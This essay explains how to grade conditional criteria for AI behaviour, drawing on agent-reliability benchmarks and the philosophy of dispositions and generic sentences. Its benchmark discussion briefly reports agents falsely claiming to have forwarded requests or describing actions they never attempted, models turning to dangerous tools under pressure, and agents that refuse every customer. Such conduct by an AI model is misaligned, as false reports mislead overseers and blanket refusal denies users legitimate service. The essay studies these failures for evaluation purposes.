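# How to State and Grade Conditional Criteria for AI Behaviour

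## What a conditional criterion leaves unsaid

A conditional criterion is a standard of the form "if situation S arises, the system would (or must) do B". Companies put such criteria into the instructions for their customer-service software, safety researchers use them to describe how an AI model handles dangerous requests, and regulators write them into the rules for self-driving vehicles. The "if" part, or antecedent, specifies the situations that count, and the "then" part, or consequent, specifies the expected behaviour. The form causes little trouble in conversation, but a grader must turn the sentence into a pass or a fail, and the wording rarely gives enough information to do that.

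Suppose a company tests its AI agent against the criterion "if a user asks for a refund outside the policy, the agent would decline". The agent is a language model, a program that generates text, with tools to look up bookings, issue credits and send messages. The company tries ten such requests, ten times each, and the agent declines 90 times out of 100. We can't tell from this whether the agent has met the criterion, because the criterion doesn't specify which requests belong in the test, how much weight each one gets, how often the agent has to decline, or what counts as declining.

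### Which situations count, and for how much

A situation is one specific way in which the antecedent can come true, such as one customer with one ticket and one complaint. Written policies have gaps, so it can be unclear whether a situation is "outside the policy". Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, audited τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which the agent has to follow a company's rules. Seven of the 50 airline tasks depended on a point where the rules gave no answer or supported more than one. For example, a customer with a basic economy ticket may not change flights but may upgrade the cabin, and the rules leave unclear whether the customer may upgrade first and then change the flight. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, has since revised many of the tasks, but Cao found that the revision allowed this workaround in one task and refused it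 in another, without changing the clause. Until someone decides such cases, part of the score depends on whether the agent's guess about the policy happens to match the guess of the person who wrote the answer key.

The result also depends on which clear cases are tested. *PropensityBench* (2025) gives models access to dangerous tools and records whether they use them. Models with low rates of use in standard tests, such as 2.2% for OpenAI's o3, reached rates as high as 59.3% under pressure. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) varied 12 features of the test environment across 23 language models. The six non-strategic features explained about as much of the models' behaviour as the six strategic ones.

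The weight each situation gets in an overall score is a separate decision. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of an agent that succeeds in 20% of attempts at a hard task and 80% at an easier one. If the hard task makes up three quarters of the workload, the overall success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. With equal weights, it would be 0.50. The company with the refund criterion could weight requests equally, by how often customers make them, or by the money at stake.

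### What counts as declining

An early version of the airline tasks counted some refusals as correct if the agent left the booking database in the right state. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a task in which the agent should look up a ticket, find that it is non-refundable and deny the refund. An agent that does nothing also passes, because the database stays unchanged. Such an agent scored 38% on the airline tasks.

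*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models three times on each of 41 office tasks in a simulated company. In one task, a customer demands a refund far above what the agent may grant. Promising the refund counts as a violation, and so does falsely claiming to have passed the request to Finance. Some replies fitted none of the patterns the researchers had defined, so they added rulings after the first round of results, including one on messages that report an action the model never tried. The new rulings reclassified 33 runs by nine models as violations. Claude Opus 5.5's violation rate rose from 17% to 22%, although the model had not changed.

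The refund criterion also requires nothing of the agent when a request is within the policy, so an agent that refuses every customer satisfies it perfectly. Sadon and colleagues guard against this with "safe twins", tasks that look the same but in which the company's records support the request. Refusing a safe twin is a failure, so the twins in effect add a second conditional criterion.

### Two quantifiers: situations and runs

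A language model usually picks each piece of text at random from a weighted set of options, so it can refuse a refund request in one run and grant the same request in another, where a run is one trial of the system in one situation. A word like "every" or "most" therefore has to apply both to the situations and to the runs within each situation.

Testers cannot eliminate the randomness just by changing a setting. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 programming tasks. In half of their configurations, they set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of text is, to zero. One agent still solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks, depending on the run. The causes they name include the limited precision of computer arithmetic and the way servers batch requests.

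A reworded request is a new situation rather than another run of the same one. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) both treat consistency under repetition and robustness under paraphrase as separate dimensions. The second paper gives "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" as an example of a harmless rewording. An agent may handle each phrasing the same way on every run and still handle the two phrasings differently.

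The response rate, written p(s), is the probability that the system shows the behaviour in situation s. Milletarì and Kundu define it for a fixed agent and a fixed grader (the person or model that decides whether a reply counts as declining), so p(s) may change if the company retrains the agent or replaces the grader. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, on 876 harmful requests, using 20 combinations of random seed and temperature. The model refused 83% of the time, but its decision changed at least once on 32% of the requests. With a different grader model, that share was 27%.

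Writing the criterion in terms of p(s) also fits a philosophical view of what such tests are for. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) treats the capabilities and tendencies of AI systems as dispositions. These are properties, like fragility, that consist in what a thing would do under certain conditions. The paper expresses a disposition as a probability of behaviour that varies with the context.

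### The readings as formulas

Let the situation weights w(s) add up to 1, let t and q be thresholds between 0 and 1, and let e be a small tolerance. The refund criterion then has at least these readings.

| Reading | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Universal, strict | The agent declines in every run of every situation | p(s) = 1 for all s |
| Universal, with tolerance | It almost always declines, whatever the situation | p(s) ≥ 1 − e for all s |
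| Existential | It declines at least sometimes, in at least one situation | p(s) > 0 for some s |
| Average | It declines often enough overall | Σ w(s) p(s) ≥ t |
| Two-level threshold | It declines often enough in enough situations | the situations with p(s) ≥ t have a total weight of at least q |
| Generic | It declines as a rule, with exceptions | no agreed formula |

A single counterexample refutes the strict universal reading, so testers who hunt for one bad reply are in effect testing that reading. With a tolerance of e = 0.05, the agent may grant one improper refund in 20. But it must stay within that rate in each situation, so a good record with one kind of request cannot make up for a bad record with another.

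The existential reading is so weak that hardly anyone would want it for refunds. It is more useful for runs. In k independent runs of one situation, the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p(s))^k and the probability that all k succeed is p(s)^k. These probabilities can differ widely. One coding agent in the experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of its tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five.

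A comparison between models can depend on the same choice. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), two OpenAI models, Luna and the stronger Sol, diagnosed software faults in three passes over the same cases. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher for Sol, but the share solved in some passes and missed in others was 7–8% for Sol and 32–36% for Luna. Sol is therefore slightly better if one success is enough and far better if all three passes must succeed.

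Most benchmarks report an average, which guarantees only a low minimum for the two-level share. If the average is m, situations with a rate below t contribute less than t per unit of weight and the rest contribute at most 1, so the share of situations at or above t is at least (m − t)/(1 − t). An average of 90% therefore guarantees that at least half of the situations reach 80%, but it doesn't guarantee that any reach 95%. To calculate the two-level share, a tester needs the whole spread of rates, which Milletarì and Kundu describe with a function F(t), the weighted share of tasks on which the agent's success rate is t or lower. A majority reading sets q just above one half, and setting q to 1 gives the universal reading with tolerance.

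Someone who says that the agent would decline probably intends the generic reading, as in "dogs bark", which is true even though some dogs don't and which doesn't specify what share of dogs do. There is no agreed formula for this reading, so a grader given a generic criterion has to replace it with one of the other readings. Choosing the replacement means deciding what the company wants, and the grader should record that decision before the results come in.

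### Two systems with the same average

System A succeeds in 10 of 10 runs in nine situations and in 0 of 10 in the tenth. System B succeeds in 9 of 10 runs in all ten situations. Ten runs are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, but if we treat the observed rates as the true ones and weight the situations equally, both systems average 90%.

If the criterion is "at least 95% in most situations", A passes because it reaches 95% in nine situations out of ten, and B fails because it never reaches 95%. If the criterion is "at least 80% in every situation", B passes because it has 90% in all of them, and A fails because it has 0% in the tenth.

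Rabanser and colleagues point out that two agents can have the same accuracy even though one always fails on the same few tasks and the other fails unpredictably. Their consistency measure, the average of (2p(s) − 1)² over the tasks, can distinguish them. An agent whose outcome never varies within a task scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0. A scores 1 and B scores 0.64. Because A scores 1 even in the situation where it always fails, the measure complements the response rates but cannot replace them.

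The outcomes of both systems have a variance of 0.09, but all of A's variance is between situations, while all of B's is between runs of the same situation. Real agents show both kinds. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that an agent running on Anthropic's Sonnet had a variance of 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between repeats of the same task, so the repeats account for a little over a fifth of the total.

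A and B pose different problems for the company with the refund desk. Its staff can look for A's bad situation and send those requests to a person. Customers can also look for it, and once they find it, every request of that kind gets them a refund. B has no such situation, but a customer who asks ten times has a 65% chance of at least one payout (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A test with a single run per situation could easily fail to distinguish the two, because A would decline nine times out of ten and nine is also the most likely count for B. One run can show that an agent was right but not that it is consistent, as *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) concludes about agents that handle medical records.

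Sadon and colleagues found a real pair of this sort. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each committed violations in 22% of their runs. On refunds and order support, Opus 5.5 committed violations in 12 of 18 runs and Astra in none. On confidential fields and planted documents, Opus 5.5 committed them in 3 of 36 runs and Astra in 12 of 36. These figures are rough because each category pools several tasks with only three runs per task, but the tied overall rate would still mislead a company choosing an agent for its refund desk.

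### Would, could and must

The meaning of a criterion depends partly on its verb. "The agent could decline" is a claim about capability, meaning what the system would succeed at if it tried, and a few successful runs may be enough to support it. "The agent would decline" is a claim about propensity, meaning what the system tends to do when it has several options. To support that claim, a tester needs to measure how often the agent declines across the situations that matter.

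Training can change what an agent would do much more than what it could do. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after reinforcement fine-tuning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts, on about 500 business tasks. On single attempts, the trained version did better in all five business areas, by 3.9 to 14.5 percentage points. When one success in 20 attempts was enough, the two versions did almost equally well. This suggests that the training mainly made the agent more likely to succeed at tasks it could already do.

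Testers do not always use the verb that their evidence supports. Voudouris and colleagues observe that tests of capability usually report an average, while tests of harmful propensities usually report the worst behaviour that a determined tester provoked. A provoked failure shows that the system could misbehave, but not how often it would do so with ordinary users.

"Must" states an obligation. One improper refund makes "the agent would always decline" false, but it only violates "the agent must decline", which still applies. An obligation is usually read as covering every case, so an average is a poor way to grade it. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat safety as a hard constraint and keep it out of their overall reliability score, since an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would look good on average. But no finite number of runs can establish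 that p(s) is exactly 1, so anyone who grades a "must" by testing has to choose a tolerance, however small. For a company that receives 1,000 improper refund requests a day, a tolerance of e = 0.01 allows about ten payouts a day.

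## The fragile glass: exceptions and suitable proportions

Philosophers ran into the same difficulty when they tried to define dispositions such as fragility. A glass can be fragile and never break, so a definition has to mention events that may never happen. The obvious candidate is a conditional definition, in which a fragile glass is one that would break if dropped.

### "It would break if dropped"

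Rudolf Carnap, who began the modern discussion in the 1920s and 1930s, hoped to define dispositions without the word "would". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives his rule for "soluble": once you put a thing into water, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. The rule doesn't tell us whether something never put into water is soluble. Defining a disposition with the plain "if" of formal logic is worse, because such a conditional is true whenever its antecedent is false. Friend and Kimpton-Nye point out in *Dispositions and Powers* that an iron pot that nobody ever puts under stress would then be as fragile as a porcelain vase. Similarly, an AI agent that never receives a refund request would meet every criterion about refunds.

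Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed a version with "would", which philosophers now call the simple conditional analysis. On this analysis, an object is disposed to M when C if and only if it would M if C were the case. M is the manifestation, such as breaking, and C is the stimulus condition, such as being dropped.

David Lewis set out the standard account of "would" in 1973. On this account, "if A were the case, B would be the case" is true when B holds in all the closest worlds where A holds. A possible world is a complete way things could have gone, and the closest ones are those most like the actual world. To judge whether a glass would break if dropped, we imagine it slipping from someone's hand in this kitchen, onto this floor, and we ignore remote possibilities such as a floor covered in feathers. The glass must break in every world that remains. Vetter stresses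 in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* that a single closest world in which the glass survives is enough to make the conditional false.

### When neither "would" nor "would not" is true

Robert Stalnaker, who had proposed a similar account, disagreed with Lewis about cases where the closest worlds differ. The stock example supposes that the French composer Bizet and the Italian composer Verdi had been compatriots. *What If Bizet and Verdi had Been Compatriots?* explains that worlds where both are Italian seem exactly as close as worlds where both are French. Lewis therefore denied both that Bizet would have been Italian and that he would not have been. Stalnaker accepted conditional excluded middle, the principle that either "if A, would B" or "if A, would not B" must hold. On his account "would" concerns a single closest world, and in any single world Bizet either is Italian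 or isn't. When two worlds tie, neither conditional is definitely true, but it is still true that one or the other holds.

Ordinary speech seems to favour Stalnaker. According to *Talking about worlds*, even Lewis conceded that his double denial sounds like a contradiction. Todd, Rabern and Schwarz, in *Illusions of Commutativity*, describe the linguistic evidence behind the principle's recent popularity. When people deny that a coin would have landed heads if flipped, they appear to claim that it would not have landed heads.

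Lewis's side can argue from the meaning of "might". Suppose that "if flipped, the coin might land heads" just means that it is false that the coin would not land heads. By conditional excluded middle, if it is false that the coin would not land heads, then it would land heads. So whatever might happen would happen, which is absurd for a coin. A defender of the principle has to reject this account of "might", and may have to give up much more. *Consequences of conditional excluded middle* argues that the principle implies that physicalism, the view that everything is physical, is false, and accepts the principle anyway.

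On both Lewis's and Stalnaker's accounts, a grader can't treat failing the test for "would break" as passing the test for "would not break". Suppose a glass breaks in some of the closest worlds where someone drops it and survives in others. Lewis would call both "it would break" and "it would not break" false, and Stalnaker would call neither definitely true. Similarly, an agent that declines a particular refund request in 60 runs out of 100 fails "the agent would decline" on the universal reading, but a report that the agent would grant the refund would be just as wrong.

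### Finks, masks and mimics

The first of the best-known objections to the simple analysis concerns finks, which remove or supply a disposition at the moment of the test. The philosopher C. B. Martin devised it in 1957 but published it only in 1994. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis (1997) imagines a sorcerer who is fond of a fragile glass and has resolved that if anyone strikes it, he will instantly cast a spell to make it sturdy. The glass would not break if struck. Yet the sorcerer has done nothing to it so far, and it is an exact duplicate of other glasses from the same production line, which are certainly fragile. Lewis concludes that the glass is fragile even though the conditional "if struck, it would break" is false.

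A mask leaves the disposition in place but blocks its effect. A glass in protective packing is still fragile, but it would not break if dropped. A mimic produces the effect without the disposition. Lewis describes a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man called the Hater of Styrofoam who tears the dish apart when he hears it. The dish would end up broken if struck, but it doesn't seem fragile.

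Lewis repaired the analysis by adding the internal cause of the response. On his version, x is disposed to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x has some intrinsic property B (one that doesn't depend on its surroundings) such that, if x underwent s and kept B for long enough, s and B would together cause r without help from any other property of x. For a glass, B is something like its molecular structure. The sorcerer's spell would remove B, but the glass still counts as fragile because it would break if it were struck and kept B.

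Masks are harder to handle this way, because the packed glass keeps its structure throughout the fall and still doesn't break. Lewis answered by specifying the stimulus more precisely. Strictly, a poison kills if swallowed without the antidote, and likewise the glass would break if struck without its packing. He handled the mimic by specifying the response as breaking by a "direct and standard process", which doesn't include the Hater.

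The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to a tension in this answer. If the packed glass is disposed to break only when struck without packing, then it differs in its dispositions from an unpacked duplicate. But Lewis's case against the simple analysis relied on the principle that duplicates have the same dispositions. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen drop that principle and keep the simple analysis. They write the absence of finks, masks and mimics into the stimulus condition when the speaker intends it. *Minkish dispositions* argues that finks refute the use of a conditional to define an everyday claim such as "the wire is live", but not its use to analyse the philosophers' formula "disposed to conduct when touched".

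Both sides agree that the packed glass survives its fall and that its survival doesn't show it is sturdy. They disagree about whether the fall satisfied the antecedent. A tester who sees an unexpected result has to decide the same question, and the answer changes the score. The fall counts as an exception if the antecedent was true, but is left out of the count if the packing kept the antecedent from being true.

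### The block with an Achilles' heel

Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, argue that an analysis built on one conditional fails however precise the conditional is. Suppose we specify the height of the drop, the hardness of the floor and the density of the air. A sturdy concrete block might have an Achilles' heel, so that a chain reaction breaks it if it lands on one particular corner at just the right angle and with just the right force. If our conditional happens to describe that drop, the block counts as fragile. Excluding finks and masks doesn't help, because nothing interferes from outside. Similarly, a crystal glass might survive one special drop but break in all the others, and it would count as sturdy if our conditional described that one drop. An object can therefore satisfy one precise conditional without being fragile, and can be fragile without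 satisfying all of them.

Comparatives are another problem. A champagne glass is more fragile than a tumbler, but a conditional is either true or false, so "it would break if dropped" cannot rank the two glasses if it is true of both. Intuitively, the champagne glass is more fragile because it would break under more conditions.

Manley and Wasserman turn this intuition into a definition. An object is disposed to M when C if it would M in some suitable proportion of C-cases, and otherwise it is not. A C-case is one specific way the stimulus condition can come about, which a tester would call a situation. The crystal glass would break in nearly all dropping-cases and the block in very few, so the glass correctly qualifies as fragile and the block does not. The packed glass also qualifies, because many dropping-cases involve no packing. One object is more fragile than another if it would break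 in a larger proportion of cases.

An earlier version of Manley and Wasserman's definition used "most" instead of "some suitable proportion". Vetter explains why they needed the weaker phrase. Their character Fred is disposed to become violent in the evening, although he does so on only about one evening in three. Other dispositions have no particular stimulus. A talkative person talks when happy or sad, in company or alone, so the relevant cases are all situations, and he may well be silent in most of them. Manley and Wasserman suspect that fragility is also a disposition to break in general, not specifically when dropped. Vetter suggests that a typical fragile glass might break in at least 70% of the cases in which someone drops it, but in less than 1% of all cases, because in nearly all of them it is standing in a cupboard.

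### An object with a 99% chance of breaking

Vetter accepts the idea of counting cases but argues that the definition still contains a universal requirement. A dropping-case counts towards fragility only if the object *would* break in it, which on the standard account means that it breaks in all the closest worlds where that case occurs. She imagines an object with a 99% chance of breaking in every dropping-case. For each case, the object survives in some of the closest worlds, so "it would break" is false. The proportion of cases that count is therefore zero, and the object is not fragile at all, which is clearly the wrong result. Real objects may be like this. The philosopher John Hawthorne has pointed out that, on some interpretations of quantum mechanics, any dropped plate has a tiny chance of flying off sideways.

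Manley and Wasserman considered chancy laws of nature and suggested replacing "would" with "would probably". Vetter distinguishes two readings of this. On the first, in many cases, the object breaks in many of the worlds belonging to that case. On the second, in many cases, the object has a high chance of breaking. Both are two-level threshold readings, where q is the required share of cases and t is the required frequency or chance of breaking within a case.

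She objects first that context now has to fix two numbers, with no reason to expect them to be equal, so anyone who prefers the more complicated definition should show what it gains. She also objects that if only the chance matters, whether the object ever breaks is irrelevant, so the definition seems to describe a disposition to have a high chance of breaking instead of a disposition to break.

Her own solution is to make each case so specific that nothing can vary within it. Each C-case becomes a centred world, which is a complete possible history with one object and one time marked. A complete history includes the outcome, so the object either breaks in a given case or doesn't, and a single count of the cases where it breaks is enough. The 99% object breaks in about 99% of the cases, so it is fragile.

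If we weight the histories by their chances, this single count is the average reading, Σ w(s) p(s) ≥ t. Manley and Wasserman themselves remark that a case should add more to an object's fragility if breaking is very probable in it than if breaking is only fairly probable. The average reading has the advantage of preserving this difference, which the two-level version loses by applying a threshold within each case.

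But the single count also merges variation between situations with variation between runs. On Vetter's account, systems A and B are equally disposed to succeed because both averaged 90%. Under Manley and Wasserman's original definition, A would succeed in nine situations out of ten and B in none. Vetter's appeal to simplicity is persuasive for glassware, since people who wash glasses rarely care whether the falls a glass survives are all of one kind. The company with the refund desk does care about such patterns, because customers can exploit A's bad situation. Vetter allows that explanatory benefits could justify a second threshold, and distinguishing A from B is such a benefit.

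### Habits, and a different "would"

In *Dispositions and habituals*, Michael Fara (2005) tried to allow for exceptions without counting cases. Wood is disposed to burn when heated, for example, but it doesn't burn in a vacuum chamber. Fara compares such claims with habitual sentences, which are closely related to generic sentences like "dogs bark". "Mary smokes when she gets home from work" can be true even if Mary skips an evening. On Fara's analysis, x is disposed to R when S if and only if x has an intrinsic property in virtue of which x Rs when S. Here "x Rs when S" is a habitual sentence, which is true if and only if all the exceptions to it are permissible.

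Yli-Vakkuri (2010), in *Conditional and Habitual Analyses of Disposition Ascriptions*, argues that this leads back to a conditional. Suppose every case in which S holds and x fails to R is a permissible exception. This is equivalent to saying that, in every case that is not a permissible exception, x Rs if S holds, which is a universal conditional with a set of unspecified cases removed. If we include possible cases as well as actual ones, it amounts to "other things being equal, x would R if S".

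Martin had already objected to that phrase. Finks and masks seem to have nothing in common except that they let the disposition or the conditional hold without the other, so we cannot say which cases to exclude unless we already understand the disposition. Without a list of excluded cases, the claim amounts to "the glass would break unless it didn't". Fara also cannot simply take habitual sentences as basic and leave out the clause about exceptions. If Mary's roommates confiscate her cigarettes every evening, she may still be disposed to smoke when she gets home, but "Mary smokes when she gets home" is no longer true. The objection is serious for a definition of dispositions but matters less for a written policy, because a company can list the permissible exceptions before the test and require the criterion to hold in every other case.

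An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* summarises a defence of conditional analyses by Daniel Bonevac, Josh Dever and David Sosa. They argue that the counterexamples work only if "would" has certain logical properties, so one could keep the analysis and choose a less familiar conditional. They single out centring, the principle that no other world is as close to the actual world as the actual world itself. Suppose someone does drop the packed glass and it survives. By centring, the only closest world is then the actual one, so "it would break if dropped" is false. A conditional without centring could still be true, for example if it concerned only worlds in which nothing unusual happens. The three also argue that Manley and Wasserman's objection depends on centring, and that a minor variant of the same counterexample defeats Manley and Wasserman's own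 proposal.

Under centring, if a customer asks for a refund and the agent declines, then "if the customer asked, the agent would decline" is true, whatever the agent might have done on a second run. One run therefore settles the claim, whereas a tester who repeats a request ten times assumes that it doesn't. But without centring, an observed failure no longer refutes the claim, so the tester needs some other rule for how much each failure counts, such as a stated proportion.

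### Who fixes the proportion and the weights?

Manley and Wasserman let the stimulus condition and the speaker's context determine the proportion. Context certainly plays a part, since what counts as fragile in aeronautics may not count as fragile in ordinary life, an example from Vetter's *Multi-track dispositions* (2013). But in her reply to Manley and Wasserman, she asks what the proportion should be suitable *for*. The obvious answer, that it must be suitable for making the definition correct, gives no guidance. We have independent intuitions about "most" and "probably" but none about "suitable proportion". And if the proportion can be below 1% for one disposition and above 70% for another, the phrase rules out very little.

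Vetter prefers to remove the stimulus condition altogether. In *Dispositions without Conditionals*, she proposes that a fragile thing is one that can easily break, meaning that it breaks in "a few" of all the possible cases and in more of them than sturdy things do. A thing is breakable if it breaks in even one case. This keeps all the thresholds low, but it is hard to apply to "disposed to sneeze when near flowers", where the condition is part of the claim. Vetter replies that philosophers largely invented the "disposed to … if …" construction and that the theory should not be built around it. Even if that reply works for ordinary English, it doesn't help with a rule about refund requests, which makes no sense without its condition.

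Even after we agree on a proportion, we still have to decide how much each case counts. A glass can be dropped in infinitely many ways, and there may be as many ways that break it as ways that don't, so counting them will not give a percentage. Manley and Wasserman hope for a natural measure like length, by which more of a 100-metre line lies beyond the two-metre mark than between the one-metre and two-metre marks. They are not confident that such a measure exists for dispositions.

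Natural measures can also conflict. Suppose a glass breaks whenever it falls from more than one metre, and we consider falls of up to four metres. The glass breaks in 75% of cases if we weight all heights equally, but in only 50% if we weight all impact speeds equally. This is because, ignoring air resistance, impact speed increases with the square root of height, so a one-metre fall ends at half the speed of a four-metre fall. If the required proportion is "more than half", the glass is disposed to break on the first weighting but not on the second.

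Vetter would avoid infinite sets by choosing a finite sample of cases with circumstances as varied as possible. Suppose Ann always gets angry when someone shouts at her, but only then. Betty sometimes gets angry when people shout at her, but also when they stare at her, when they politely ask her to wait, or when she doesn't get the dessert she wanted. Even if both get angry in about the same share of cases, Vetter would call Betty more irascible, because her anger is harder to avoid. A varied sample is meant to capture this. But someone still has to decide which circumstances count as different. If shouting at work and shouting at home count as two kinds instead of one, Ann's share goes up. And in an office where everyone shouts, weighting the cases by how often they occur could make Ann the more irascible one.

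Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. If one glass breaks in every case where a second does, and in some others too, no choice of weights can make the first less fragile than the second. But when each glass survives some falls that break the other, which one is more fragile can depend on the weights.

Manley and Wasserman accept some vagueness here, which seems right for the word "fragile". People can pack and carry glasses without agreeing on borderline cases. But a company setting a pass mark for a refund agent has to decide such cases, and it has to choose the number itself because neither the meaning of "would" nor the agent's behaviour determines it.

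## Mosquitoes carry malaria: what generic statements allow

A company can avoid choosing a number by writing "the agent declines refunds outside the policy". This is a generic sentence, like "dogs bark", with no quantity word such as "all" or "most". People understand such sentences easily, but linguists and philosophers have argued for decades about what makes them true. The dispute matters to testers because they often write criteria and report results in this form.

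### Neither "all" nor "most"

"Ravens are black" is true although some ravens are albinos, so it can't mean that all ravens are black. "Most" works for ravens but not for every generic statement. People accept "mosquitoes carry malaria", although very few mosquitoes do, and reject "books are paperbacks", although most books are. *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* (Cella, Marchak and colleagues, 2022) gives an even harder pair. "Ducks lay eggs" seems true and "ducks are female" seems false, although more ducks are female than lay eggs.

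People accept some types of generic statement more often than others. In an experiment described in *Generalizing About Striking Properties*, adults accepted generics like "tigers have stripes" 96% of the time, ones like "ducks lay eggs" 85% of the time, and ones like "sharks attack people" 77% of the time.

As with "would", rejecting a generic doesn't commit anyone to its opposite, since "books are not paperbacks" is false too.

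### Majorities and comparisons

Ariel Cohen's *Generics and Mental Representations* proposes that "Ks are F" is true if and only if the probability that a K is F is above 0.5. A speaker who uses the generic also presupposes that the Ks are homogeneous, meaning that the probability stays about the same however we naturally divide them up. Most Israelis live on the coastal plain, but "Israelis live on the coastal plain" sounds wrong because, if we divide Israelis by region, everyone in some groups lives there and nobody in others does. "Israelis usually live on the coastal plain" is fine because "usually" carries no such presupposition. "Books are paperbacks" fails in the same way as the first sentence if we divide books by binding. But dividing ravens by colour would also rule out "ravens are black", so the account needs a reason why we divide books by binding but not ravens by colour.

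The two systems that each succeeded in 90% of runs differ in homogeneity. B succeeds at the same rate in every situation, so "B succeeds" is acceptable on Cohen's account. A always fails in one situation out of ten. If that situation is a natural category, such as refunds for cancelled flights, we can say only that A usually succeeds.

Cohen offers a second reading for mosquitoes. *Relative Readings* argues that some generics, like some sentences with "many", compare a kind with its alternatives. Mosquitoes carry malaria more often than other insects do, and lions have manes more often than other animals do. Lions are no more often male than other animals, so "lions are male" is false. But on this reading, any small difference would be enough to make a generic true. Van Rooij and Schulz (2021) point out in *A Causal Power Semantics for Generic Sentences* that dogs are presumably more likely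 than other animals to have three legs, but "dogs have three legs" is still false.

### Danger and normality

The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie argues that the danger of malaria explains why "mosquitoes carry malaria" is true. On her account, generics express the mind's default way of generalising, which doesn't work by counting. A generic about a striking property, such as a dangerous one, is true if some members of the kind have the property and the others are disposed to have it. If the property concerns something characteristic of the kind, such as how an animal reproduces, only some members need to have it. Otherwise, almost all of them must. In every case, the exceptions must simply lack the property rather than have a positive alternative to it. "Books are paperbacks" is false because hardbacks have a different kind of binding.

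These conditions fit the examples well, partly because each type has its own condition. They also use the notion of a disposition, so they would be circular for anyone who follows Fara in defining dispositions by habitual sentences. *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences* (Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz, 2024) reports three preregistered experiments in which danger made people more willing to accept a generic, but perhaps by less than earlier work suggested.

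On normality accounts, "ravens are black" means that normal ravens are black. This fits default reasoning, in which we infer that Tweety the bird flies and withdraw the conclusion when we learn that Tweety is a penguin. But "mosquitoes carry malaria" is true even though a mosquito without malaria is normal, and "lions have manes" is true even though a lioness without a mane is normal. A defender can reply that lions can be normal in several ways, one of which involves having a mane. But one of those ways also involves being male, so the defender still has to explain why "lions are male" is false. Martin's objection to "other things being equal" also applies to "normal".

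### Representativeness and causes

Van Rooij and Schulz combine comparison and danger in one formula. A generic is acceptable when the property is highly representative of the kind, where

representativeness = typicality × impact.

Let r be the share of the kind that has the property, and b the share of the alternatives that has it. Typicality is (r − b)/(1 − b), or r if there are no alternatives to compare. Impact is 1 by default and higher for properties that provoke a strong, usually negative, emotional reaction.

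Some invented figures illustrate this. If 95% of tigers and 5% of other animals have stripes, the typicality is 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. If 40% of lions and no other animals have manes, the typicality is 0.4. For "lions are male" it is zero, because r and b are both one half. If 1% of mosquitoes and no other insects carry malaria, the typicality is only 0.01, so the impact would have to be about 95 for mosquitoes to match the tigers. Van Rooij and Schulz admit they have little to offer as a measure of impact. The formula therefore allows "mosquitoes carry malaria" to be true but doesn't predict it.

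"Books are paperbacks" is a harder test. If 70% of books are paperbacks and almost nothing else is, the typicality is 0.7, well above that of manes. To reject the sentence, van Rooij and Schulz need another of their requirements, that the difference between books and other things stays high across relevant backgrounds. Like Cohen's homogeneity requirement, this rules out the sentence but leaves open which backgrounds are relevant.

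Frequencies alone also can't distinguish a rule from a coincidence. In *Generic Sentences*, van Rooij and Schulz imagine a Mr X whose ten children all happen to be girls. "Children of Mr X are girls" still seems false, because being his child doesn't explain being a girl. They therefore suggest that many generics describe a causal power, the probability p that the kind would produce the property if no other cause were present. Suppose other causes produce the property at the background rate b, independently of the kind. The property then appears with probability r = p + b − pb, where subtracting pb avoids double-counting the cases in which both causes operate. Solving for p gives (r − b)/(1 − b), which is the formula for typicality. If 30% of headaches go away without aspirin and 65% with it, aspirin has a causal power of 0.35/0.70 = 0.5. Van Rooij and Schulz don't extend this account to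 generics such as "Bishops move diagonally", which states a rule of chess.

### Does a generic contain a hidden quantity?

The standard view in linguistics is that a generic contains an unpronounced operator, Gen, that works much like "usually" (*MGen*, 2025). Leslie rejects this view, and a recent study supports her. In *Generics are not quantificational*, Cilleruelo Calderón, Almotahari and colleagues (2026) compared thousands of naturally occurring generics with quantified sentences, using the probabilities that language models assign to them. The probabilities reflected many known facts about the meaning of quantifiers, as well as differences between generics and their quantified counterparts. The paper concludes that generics don't encode quantities at all.

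This is good evidence that no ordinary quantifier can replace a generic without changing its meaning. It is weaker evidence against Gen, because a silent operator could express a quantity that no spoken word does. A grader has a problem either way, because the sentence either has no hidden quantity to use as a pass mark or has one that varies a great deal between generics. Earlier work on a smaller collection, *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?* (Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues, 2024), estimated that about 20% of the generics analysed express only weak generalisations.

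### Weak evidence, strong conclusions

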